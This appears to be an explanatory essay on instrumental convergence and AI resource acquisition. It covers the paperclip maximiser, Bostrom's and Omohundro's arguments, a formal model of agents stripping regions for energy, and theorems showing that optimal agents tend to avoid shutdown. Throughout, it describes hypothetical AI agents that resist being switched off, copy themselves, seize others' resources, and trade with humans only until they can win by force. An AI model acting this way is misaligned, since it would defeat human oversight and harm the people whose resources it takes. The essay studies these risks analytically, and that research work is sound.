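# Instrumental convergence toward resource acquisition and the risk of encountering other agents

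## Final goals, instrumental goals and the paperclip maximiser

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental goals. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for their results, whether a person, a company or a computer program. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with the final goal. "Wants" describes what an agent's choices aim at and doesn't imply feelings. For example, a novelist who wants to finish a book and a runner who wants to win a race have different final goals, but both want a good night's sleep.

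Most writing on the subject concerns hypothetical AI systems far more capable than people, because the claim would allow predictions about them from very little information. An observer who did not know such a system's purpose could still expect it to seek matter, energy, space, time, computation and money, because these resources have many uses. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford University, gave the claim its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His main argument about resources concerns an agent without rivals, and he warned in the same paper that the possibility of rivals might change his conclusion.

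### Expected utility and discounting

The agent in these arguments is usually a maximiser, which picks whatever action it expects to yield the most of what it values. Utility is economists' term for a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose an agent values only paperclips and has one spool of wire. It can bend the wire into 1,000 paperclips with certainty, or use all the wire to build a machine that has a 60 per cent chance of producing 2,500 paperclips and otherwise produces none. The machine's expected yield is 0.6 × 2,500 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,500 paperclips, so an agent that maximises expected paperclips builds it. If the chance of success were only 30 per cent, the expected yield would be 750, and the same agent with the same goal would bend the wire instead.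 The risk of another agent stealing the machine could lower the chance of success that much.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a theorem from economics to argue that a capable agent would behave like this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short conference talk. An agent that does not act as if it were maximising expected utility leaves itself open to losing resources without gaining anything it values. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. Opponents add to these losses because they gain by finding such inconsistencies and betting against them.

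Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker who would exploit it, or that declines all bets, loses little by leaving some incoherence in its beliefs and saves the effort of removing it. Omohundro anticipated part of this. He expects a system that can rewrite itself to repair weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet, if the repair takes few enough resources. So even the assumption that the agent is a maximiser depends somewhat on which other agents it expects to meet.

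A maximiser with a modest goal can still keep acquiring resources, because it always chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can still raise the probability that it has made 32 good ones by testing them repeatedly, with a smaller gain each time. As long as it loses nothing by using resources and no other action has a higher expected utility, it keeps testing and acquiring resources for the tests.

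The wire example leaves out time. Many models include it through a discount factor, the weight an agent gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward three steps away has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. If the machine takes three steps to deliver, its 1,500 expected paperclips are worth about 1,094 now, still more than the 1,000 the agent could have immediately. If it takes five steps, they are worth about 886, less than the immediate 1,000. An agent with a discount factor of 1 values a reward the same whenever it arrives.

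Bostrom argues that impatience would not necessarily make an agent soon stop gathering resources, even in space, where the speed of light limits how fast it can grow. If a spacecraft were to launch 100 million years from now, the agent would place very little value today on whatever it might collect, but the same discount factor would also shrink the present value of the resources needed for the launch.

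### Where the paperclips come from

The agent that values only paperclips is the field's best-known thought experiment, and it has been attributed to both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned a "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips" in passing on 11 March 2003, in a message to the Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. That summer, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

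Yudkowsky's message came some months before Bostrom's paper, which Bostrom presented at a conference that opened in late July. But people write conference papers well ahead, so the dates don't settle who had the idea first. The paper cites other work by Yudkowsky but gives no source for the paperclip example. Asked whether the idea was Bostrom's, in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), Yudkowsky replied "As far as I know, it's me", and then "It could still be Bostrom."

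Reference works also disagree about who came up with the paperclip maximiser. The current wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, is titled *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* and credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. An older version, titled *Paperclip maximizer*, traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The book chapter *The Misfit Prodigy* credits Bostrom.

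They also differ over what the story is for. Yudkowsky dislikes the familiar version, in which somebody tells an AI to run a paperclip factory and it takes the instruction too far. In the conversation that MIRI published, he recalls answering people who felt that humanity should not stand in the way of smarter beings, since whatever those beings made would surely be worthwhile. He feared that an AI would end up with an essentially random goal, best satisfied by some tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip. He says that no serious laboratory would ask for paperclips, but that engineers find it hard to give a system the goal they intend and ensure that it keeps that goal. The paperclip stands for anything that would seem worthless even to someone with very broad sympathies. The Alignment Forum's change of title from paperclips to squiggles is consistent with this reading.

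In Bostrom's 2003 story, which is closer to the popular one, well-meaning programmers make a serious mistake in designing the goal system. How an agent got its goal matters a good deal to anyone trying to build a safe AI, but much less for predicting what the agent does next, because a paperclip maximiser has the same reasons for acting either way.

### Two theses about intelligence and goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. This definition leaves open whether a paperclip maximiser would count as wise or fully rational in some richer sense.

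Yudkowsky defends the thesis by arguing that an agent that valued paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well as a civilisation that made them for pay. He imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it makes. People would work out how to make a great many, while still growing food and researching better methods. A civilisation spread over many galaxies could take up a similar offer, and it would understand that if aliens attacked, it had to survive the war to keep making paperclips.

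The argument is persuasive about which agents could exist, but it doesn't show that every mind keeps its goals as it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky grants that humans probably wouldn't keep theirs. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis than Bostrom's, and begins by arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals are physically possible.

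The instrumental convergence thesis is Bostrom's reason for thinking that we can predict some of what intelligent agents will do, even if their final goals could be anything. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and that this is true for many different goals and in many different situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals from changing), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection (finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into what one values) and resource acquisition.

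The thesis covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not all of them. An instrumental goal that helps nearly every agent in one situation may help few in another, such as when an agent is surrounded by others of equal strength rather than alone. The thesis also does not predict particular actions, and Bostrom expects a superintelligence to find ways of achieving these goals that would not readily occur to a human.

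Bostrom acknowledges Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) as a forerunner. It argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. A robot can't play chess while it is switched off, so a capable enough robot whose only goal is to play chess will resist being switched off. It will also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources that belong to others. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, and nobody would say they have a drive to file them.

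### The singleton and the agents it leaves out

Bostrom's picture of unlimited expansion applies to a singleton. He defined the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. Below, the word means an agent with no significant rival. A rival is another agent that has a different final goal and can use, take or destroy the same resources.

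Whether an agent is a singleton depends on which other agents are within reach. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or alien civilisations could reach it, while many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other. An agent that controls everything it can see could therefore be wrong to think it is a singleton, because a rival it cannot see might already be approaching.

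Bostrom wrote that an agent competing with others of similar power may find further resources not worth pursuing, and that an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. More broadly, if a superintelligence cannot rule out the existence of other powerful superintelligences, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend" and may qualify them significantly. A footnote gives the example of an agent that suspects it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence and acts on its guesses about what sort of simulation it is in.

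The presence of other agents can also give an agent reasons, which it would not have alone, to change the final goals it is usually expected to protect. Bostrom allows that an agent might adopt a new final goal of honouring its past commitments, and let others verify the change, because partners would not otherwise trust it to keep a bargain. Omohundro credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent in a conflict might add a desire for retribution to its utility function, even where retaliating would leave it worse off, and reveal this to its opponents as a deterrent.

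The possibility of encountering other agents could change how a paperclip maximiser pursues resources. It might grow faster to get ahead of them, or divert resources from growth to defence. It might make its paperclips early, before anyone can stop it, or bargain with the other agents if that would yield more paperclips than fighting them. Its choice will depend partly on where the other agents come from.

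Some other agents would be present from the start. A new AI system would share the Earth with humans and perhaps with other AI systems, and Bostrom remarks that humans might be a threat to it and are certainly a physical resource. In a 2003 paper, he thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would be "unrivalled", able to kill all other agents, persuade them to change their behaviour or block their interference. This is most plausible if the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes days, a possibility he raised in the same paper. If several systems of similar ability arrive together, none of them begins as a singleton. If the agent suspects that it is in a simulation, the suspected simulator would also be present from the start, though the agent would have no obvious way to fight it.

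Other agents may be far away, and the maximiser may meet them only after it has spread. Bostrom describes expansion by von Neumann probes, self-reproducing spacecraft that could settle a large part of the observable universe using little more than the resources needed to launch the first one. He notes that this assumes no intelligent life lives there. The maximiser would have to decide how to expand before it knew whether this assumption was true.

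The maximiser may also create agents itself. Copying software takes few resources once the hardware exists, and a system at risk of destruction has reason to spread copies of itself, or proxy agents that serve its goal, over a wide area. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) makes this point and adds that the original will usually still want to preserve itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of any other agent's, including its copies'. A copy whose final goal has changed is a rival that starts with everything the original knew when it made the copy.

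## Why almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants diamonds have different goals, but both need matter and energy. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives two more examples. One agent wants only to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible, so it builds a fortress around the button and stores energy for repairs. The other wants a happy civilisation spread across many galaxies, and more resources would make it a little larger and longer-lived.

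Bostrom's argument that such agents would all acquire resources, if they have no rivals, has four steps:

1. Almost every goal takes physical or computational means to achieve.
2. With mature technology, an agent can turn basic resources such as matter and energy to almost any use.
3. Once an agent can build self-copying probes, each further unit of resources costs it very little.
4. A maximiser goes on acquiring resources for as long as the expected gain exceeds the cost.

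### From goals to resources

The chess robot in Omohundro's example needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and lessons. Because it values only winning at chess, nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing a bank. A later post on his site, Self-Aware Systems, argues that the robot should prefer to get resources early, since it can then use them for longer and stop others from taking them first. It should also divide them among their uses so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in each. If another unit of energy would win five more games when spent on search but only two when spent on guarding its hardware, the robot should move energy from guarding to search until the gains are equal.

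Even if resources help with a goal, acquiring them is the best strategy only if no strategy without it does better. Arbital gives the example of paying somebody $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco, which gets you there but is a poor plan if somebody else sells the ticket for $400. The broad strategy of acquiring resources passes this test for most goals. If a paperclip maximiser could make 10^55 paperclips from the stars within its reach, it is hard to think of a way to make more by leaving the stars alone. A narrow strategy, such as mining with pickaxes, would probably fail the test, because there are likely to be better ways to get the ore.

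Extra options by themselves can't lower the best expected value available to an agent. Let Π₁ be the set of plans an agent could carry out now, and let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of them. The best expected value in Π₂ is at least as high as the best in Π₁, because the agent can always ignore the new plans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives this result, on the condition that the old plans remain available without the agent giving anything up and are worth as much as before. But real acquisition takes time, changes the environment and can provoke others to respond, so an agent that gathers resources may lose some of the plans it started with. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), treating resources as useful for any end whatever also involves "quite a bit of idealization".

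A resource's usefulness also depends on technology. Uranium ore, for example, was of little use to a medieval potter. Bostrom therefore assumes mature technology, with which an agent could use matter and energy to run a mind faster and for longer, create new lives, or build backups and defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. He allows that investing in further resources may often not be worthwhile for an agent without this technology.

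Even a singleton might decline to develop a particular technology. Bostrom says this could happen, for example, if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, if the singleton discounts the future very heavily, or if a final goal or binding commitment forbids the technology. A singleton that isn't sure it will stay united might also avoid technologies that would help a rebellion, even if they had good uses.

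Self-copying probes can reduce the effort an agent spends on acquiring resources from each new planetary system. Suppose a probe reaches a new system and builds two copies from local material, and each copy does the same elsewhere. After ten rounds the newest generation numbers 1,024, but the agent has had to build and launch only the first probe. Expansion could then be worthwhile even if each new system added very little. The effort stays this low only if the probes keep serving the agent's goal and nobody resists them.

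Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every available joule of energy: for every plan, there is another plan that uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. The comparison must include the consequences of getting that joule. If trying to get it started a war, the plan that used it might no longer be better.

A paperclip maximiser that also valued wire for its own sake might make fewer paperclips, because it would have a reason to keep the wire. An agent with several values may also turn down resources it could use. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad observes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

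### Agents that seem to need very little

Bostrom argues that even an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet would gather resources from across the cosmos. It would use the surplus to build computers that find better uses for the planet and ever stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the last, but he expects each to take less effort too, so the process might continue indefinitely.

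Whether an agent keeps having a reason to acquire resources depends on how fast the benefit of each acquisition falls compared with its downside. Suppose the agent faces an 8 per cent chance of losing the planet, and each star system it acquires halves the remaining chance. The first four systems reduce the risk by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 percentage points. If the downside of acquiring a system is always as bad for the agent as 0.75 points of risk, it acquires three systems and stops. If the downside starts at that level and halves with each system, the agent never has a reason to stop.

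The drawbacks of further action matter just as much for the agent that wants 32 paperclips and keeps testing them. Suppose it sees a one-in-a-million chance that something is wrong, and each round of inspection and repair removes 90 per cent of the remaining doubt. The first round raises the probability of success by 0.0000009 and the next by 0.00000009. If the rounds have no drawbacks for the agent, it always carries out another.

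If each round had even a tiny downside, equivalent to a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the agent would stop after three rounds. Similarly, if seizing a planet carried a one-in-100,000 chance of provoking somebody to destroy the paperclips, the agent would lose more by seizing it than it could gain from better checking. So in this example, a singleton has a strong reason to acquire resources without limit, but an agent with neighbours has a much weaker one, unless it thinks they are more dangerous if it leaves them alone.

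### The objection from discounting

Bostrom argues that an impatient agent need not eventually stop expanding, because discounting shrinks the value of what the agent gives up for a later launch as well as the value of the later rewards (see the previous section). This answers the objection that discounting shrinks the value of later rewards exponentially, while the volume of space an agent can reach grows at most with the cube of time.

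Let γ be the discount factor, and suppose a probe launched at step T costs c and brings in resources worth r after a further d steps. Its value to the agent today is

γ^T × (γ^d × r − c).

The launch date T appears only outside the brackets, so a later launch makes the total smaller but can't turn a gain into a loss. For example, let γ be 0.9, c be 4 and r be 10. If the probe takes 5 steps to pay off, the amount in brackets is 5.9 − 4 = 1.9, and launching is worthwhile at every date. If it takes 10 steps, the amount is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, and launching is never worthwhile.

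Bostrom allows for the delay with the words "modulo a constant factor", but that factor can determine whether the agent expands at all. His reply rebuts the idea that a discounting agent will expand for a while and then lose interest. It doesn't show that a very impatient agent would start expanding. Even an agent that does expand would trade away its rights to the far future for very little today, because it values them so little now.

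### Which goals stop the argument

A penalty on effort stops the 32-paperclip agent, but it is hard to specify whose effort counts. Arbital's *Mild optimization* warns that an agent meant to do a job adequately and then stop might build a second AI to do the job for it. Building the second AI could take little effort, but that AI might then work without limit. The penalty would have to cover everything the agent's creations do.

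A deadline can also remove the reason to keep acquiring resources. If the goal is to have 32 good paperclips at noon, nothing the agent acquires or checks after noon can change whether it succeeded. It has no reason to launch probes, though it may still seize whatever it can reach and use before noon. "As soon as possible" doesn't work as a deadline, because an agent that has delivered the paperclips can keep looking for mistakes to correct.

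A limit on side effects would penalise the agent for changing the world more than its task requires. Arbital's *Low impact* describes one version, in which the penalty is proportional to the expected distance between the world after the agent's plan and the world if the agent had done nothing. Taking over a galaxy to check 32 paperclips would incur an enormous penalty. But an agent told to cure cancer might also kill people to keep the death rate the same as if it had done nothing. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything as it would have been, and the limit on side effects would then be a reason to acquire resources. The penalty might also give no reason to prefer one plan to another, because even the smallest action can eventually alter storms all over the world, so every plan may seem to have the same huge impact.

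An agent whose goal is easily satisfied can still have a reason to acquire resources. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. It prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car to one with a probability of 0.999, so it can have the same reason to gather resources as the agent that wants 32 paperclips.

A better rule would let the agent accept any plan with expected utility of at least 0.95. It could then paint one car and stop, but it wouldn't have to. Filling the galaxy with pink cars also meets the threshold, and so, probably, does a plan in which the agent rewrites itself as a maximiser. Jessica Taylor's proposed "quantilizer" aims for a random outcome from, say, the best 1 per cent instead of the single best one. Arbital describes this as progress because a quantilizer isn't equally willing to become a maximiser, but raises the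 concern that it would fall short of good long-run outcomes that are very unlikely by default.

The clearest exception to the argument is an agent with several of these limits at once. According to Arbital, an agent would acquire only the minimum it needed if it had a penalty on its impact and goals it could satisfy in a bounded region of space and time with bounded effort. Most goals that can be written in a simple formal language wouldn't have both properties. We therefore have reason to expect that designers will have to build the limits in deliberately, but we can't infer from this how often they will succeed.

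### A universe divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares turned the informal argument into a mathematical model. They wanted to test the suggestion that a powerful agent might leave humans alone, either because it doesn't care about them or because resources are plentiful elsewhere.

Their universe consists of n regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. For example, it may be unable to affect a distant region until it has spent the resources that represent a spacecraft. Each action changes the region's state and returns some resources to the agent, perhaps more than it put in and perhaps fewer. Eventually the agent halts. Its utility is the sum of the values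 it places on the final states of the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent chooses whichever feasible strategy makes this sum largest. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value for every possible state of the region. Anything it does in such a region must be for resources it can use elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it loses none of the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields new ones. Solar panels are their example of a cheap lunch, since they eventually return the energy used to make them. The formal definition is stricter, because every step must return everything it used. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

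Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region that offers a cheap lunch, and its best strategy leaves enough resources unused to take it. The agent loses nothing by taking the lunch, so at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region, though another might leave the region alone.

A stronger result applies when the extra resources are useful. Let u be the highest utility that the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from this one. If a cheap lunch in this region would supply the resources for a strategy worth more than u, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. This is because the agent is indifferent to the state of the region itself, so a strategy that takes nothing from it can't achieve more than u.

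An agent that cares a little about the region may still extract its resources. Let Δu be the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility. If the new strategy is worth more than u + Δu, the agent still extracts the resources.

### An example with two regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with regions made of bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X. Burning a 0 or a 1 produces one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. Flipping a 0 to a 1 uses one unit of energy. The agent wants 1s, but may value them more in some regions than in others.

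In a simple example, an agent starts with no energy in a world with two regions of four bits each, a factory and a garden. The factory's bits all start at 0, and each one the agent flips to 1 adds 1 to its utility. The garden's bits are all 1, and the agent is indifferent to them. If it leaves the garden alone, it must burn one factory bit to get the energy to flip another, so it ends with two 1s and a utility of 2. If it burns the garden's four bits instead, it can flip all four factory bits and reach a utility of 4. Every optimal strategy therefore burns the whole garden for energy.

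Now suppose the agent places some value on each 1 that survives in the garden. Its total utility becomes:

| Value of each 1 in the garden | Leave the garden alone | Burn two garden bits | Burn all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

If the agent values each 1 in the garden at 0.25, it cares about the garden but still destroys it. It prefers to spare the garden only if that value is above 0.5, and at exactly 0.5 it is indifferent.

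Even a value of 0.75 might not help anyone who lived in the garden. Suppose its bits were 1, 0, 1, 0 and the inhabitants liked them that way. The agent would keep the two 1s and burn the two 0s, raising its utility from 3.5 to 4.5. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach the same conclusion in their version: the agent either strips a region for resources or rearranges it to suit its own values, and neither is likely to satisfy the people living there.

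The garden would be safe if the agent had to use a unit of energy on transport for every unit it collected there, because it would then gain nothing by burning the bits. MIRI's *New paper*, a short announcement of the work, includes this condition in its summary: agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided those resources are worth more than the ones used to extract them.

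Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that the resources needed to collect the Earth's energy would deter an agent from taking it. Each square metre of land receives about 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about 10^8 joules, or ten days' worth of sunlight. Even though there is far more energy elsewhere in space, the agent has reason to take the Earth's energy too, unless collecting it uses more than it yields.

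### When the agent trades and when it takes

Some of the critics whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer expected advanced AI systems to behave ethically because trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. The model supports this only as long as trading yields the agent more than it could get by force or any other means. Suppose trade with the people in a region would bring in 30 units of resources, while conquest would bring in 50 and use up 25 in the fighting. Conquest nets 25, so the agent trades. If the agent becomes strong enough to win while using up only 10, conquest nets 40 and the agent attacks.

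Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect a machine to trade with humans only while it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The agent in their model has no loyalty to its trading partners, so a long record of honest trade wouldn't show what it would do after the balance of power changed.

These conclusions depend on strong simplifications. The agent can find the best of all feasible strategies, which no real system could do in a complicated world. It can act in every region at once, so attending to one never distracts it from another. Only the final state counts, so the agent is indifferent to delay. It is also outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can destroy it unless the modeller adds a rule that allows it. Thorstad raises further objections to the model in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

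The model's treatment of other agents is especially limited. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that the model can include them only if the agent has some general way to predict what will happen in the regions they occupy. The regions also affect each other only through the resources that the agent moves between them. If the agent attacks the people in the garden, they can destroy the resources it committed to the attack, but they can't strike back at the factory.

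## Keeping options open and the theorems about power

An agent's resources are the things it controls, and its options are the futures it can still bring about. More resources usually mean more options, but an agent can lose options without losing resources. A paperclip maximiser with a spool of steel wire could make it into paperclips, a machine or a fence. Once it has made the paperclips, it still owns the same amount of steel, but it can no longer use the wire for the machine or the fence. An agent can also gain options without acquiring anything, for example by learning a new technique.

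An option can be valuable even if the agent never uses it. Suppose the wire would make 1,000 paperclips, and there is a 50 per cent chance that a thief will come tomorrow and take any unfenced paperclips. A fence uses enough wire for 300 paperclips. An agent that makes all the paperclips today expects to keep 500 of them, and one that builds the fence today will have 700. If the agent can wait until it knows whether the thief is coming, it will have 1,000 half the time and 700 the other half, or 850 on average. Keeping both options open for a day is therefore worth 150 paperclips.

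The best-known theorems about power rely on an observer's ignorance of the agent's goal. The observer has a reason to expect the agent to keep its options open, because a larger set of futures is more likely to include the one the agent likes best. This is true even if the agent knows what is coming and would gain nothing from an option it will never use.

### Measuring power

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved their theorems about models called Markov decision processes. Such a model lists the states the world could be in and the actions the agent can take. It also gives the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the current state and the action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the reward the agent collects whenever it is in that state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gives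 the agent the largest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted.

Turner and colleagues kept the states and actions fixed and varied the reward function, to find out which actions are best for many different goals. They measured how well placed an agent is in a state s with a quantity called POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can expect from s onwards. E is the average over reward functions drawn from a probability distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next. An agent that receives a reward of r at every later step has a discounted total of rγ/(1 − γ), so the fraction at the front turns the total back into r. POWER is therefore the average reward per step for an agent that acts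 perfectly on a goal chosen at random.

For example, an agent at a fork can take a tunnel to one room or a bridge to a landing with doors to three others. It can't leave a room once it has entered. We draw each room's reward independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

In the tunnel room the agent has no choice, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. On the landing it can pick the best of the three rooms. The highest of n such draws averages n/(n + 1), so its POWER there is 3/4.

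Now suppose the agent cares only about which room it ends up in. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best room lies beyond the bridge with probability 3/4. This probability equals the POWER of the landing only because the tunnel leads to a single room. If the tunnel led to a choice of two rooms, the probability would fall to 3/5, while POWER would still be 3/4 on the landing and would be 2/3 at the end of the tunnel.

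The bridge also takes one step longer, which matters to an impatient agent. If only the rooms bring a reward, the agent crosses the bridge when γ times the best reward there exceeds the reward in the tunnel room, which happens with probability 0.75γ. This is about 68 per cent with a discount factor of 0.9, but 45 per cent with a factor of 0.6. So if the place with more options takes longer to reach, most random goals may favour the place with fewer.

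### What "most goals" means

These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. If we put all the reward in the tunnel room, POWER would be 1 there and 0 on the landing. Turner and colleagues therefore asked what happens when the same rewards are swapped among the states.

Rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 0 can be arranged among the four rooms in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 in the tunnel room, and the other 18 put it beyond the bridge. The split is the same for any four different numbers. In the theorems, "most goals" means that, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour one action as favour the other. Every rearrangement counts equally, however unlikely anyone would be to build an agent with that goal, so the theorems are not about most of the goals that people, companies or AI systems actually have.

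The main theorem concerns an agent that compares long-run average rewards and ignores any reward it collects on the way, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. Let D and D′ be two sets of ways the agent could spend the long run, such as staying in a particular room or going round a particular circuit. The theorem requires that D contain a copy of D′, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns everything in D′ into something in D. It also requires that D and D′ share no states with any other long-run outcome that could be best for some goal. If both conditions hold, D contains an optimal outcome for at least as many rearrangements as D′ does.

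At the fork, D′ consists of staying in the tunnel room, and D consists of staying in one of the three rooms beyond the bridge. Swapping the label of the tunnel room with that of any of those three gives the copy of D′ within D. It also turns every goal that favours the tunnel into one that favours the bridge, and never turns two different goals into the same one. Goals that favour the tunnel therefore can't outnumber those that favour the bridge. Because there are two more rooms beyond the bridge, the numbers can't always be equal either.

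A related theorem covers every discount factor, but its symmetry condition is harder to meet. Every sequence of steps the agent could take after one action must have a copy among those it could take after the other, and the agent must have no other way to reach the states that follow each action. The fork doesn't meet this condition because only the bridge has a landing, so the theorem doesn't rule out the reversal we saw for an impatient agent.

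The main theorem applies directly to switching an agent off, which models often represent as a state that the agent can't leave. If there are at least two other states where it could stay for good, ending up elsewhere is best under more rearrangements than shutdown is. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost ends the game at once, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most rearrangements make it best to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. The result concerns only where the agent ends up, so a robot might still pause in the middle of a room, but it would tend not to stay there forever.

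A state can have more POWER than another even when going there is suboptimal for most reward functions, as in an environment that Turner and colleagues describe. POWER is an average, so a few goals that gain a great deal from a state can raise its POWER even if most goals do slightly better elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but their theorems don't prove it. They say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Their model contains a single agent, and any others are part of the rules by which the world changes, like the ghosts in Pac-Man. Later work extended POWER to two agents.

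### Agents that are not optimal

Real systems fall short of optimal policies, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. Suppose a decision procedure has adjustable settings, such as a reward function, and ends up with an outcome from either set A or set B. It is retargetable from A to B if one way of rearranging the settings turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. Then at least as many rearrangements favour B as favour A. If n ways of rearranging the settings do this and never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many rearrangements favour B as favour A.

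Even a simple procedure can be retargetable. One that takes a number from 1 to 6 and runs into the ghost only if the number is 1 is retargetable towards survival, because swapping 1 with any other number changes the outcome. A procedure that always runs into the ghost isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

What the settings control also matters. For example, an agent might have five actions and die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the settings attach rewards directly to the actions, four times as many rearrangements favour one of the other actions as favour climbing down, so the agent tends to die. If they attach rewards to what the agent sees much later, it tends to climb down, because staying alive lets it reach more of those outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

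Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theory with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards will make it leave. An algorithm that explores better can be more retargetable. If it trains an agent that stays in the first room for a key, swapping the values of keys and swords can make it train one that leaves to fetch a sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will usually be more retargetable, and that the agents they produce will tend more strongly to seek power. According to Turner's summary of the n-to-1 result in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a greater proportion of settings lead an agent to seek power when more power is at stake.

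Turner no longer thinks the original theorem is very relevant to alignment. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorem, saying that the post was technically correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that the post gives a very unrealistic picture of reward. Rewards during training change how an agent behaves, but they don't necessarily become what the agent aims for. He considers the work on retargetability more realistic about this.

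### Whether agents pursue what would help them

Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with many goals. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he wouldn't give up the time it would take and might well fail anyway.

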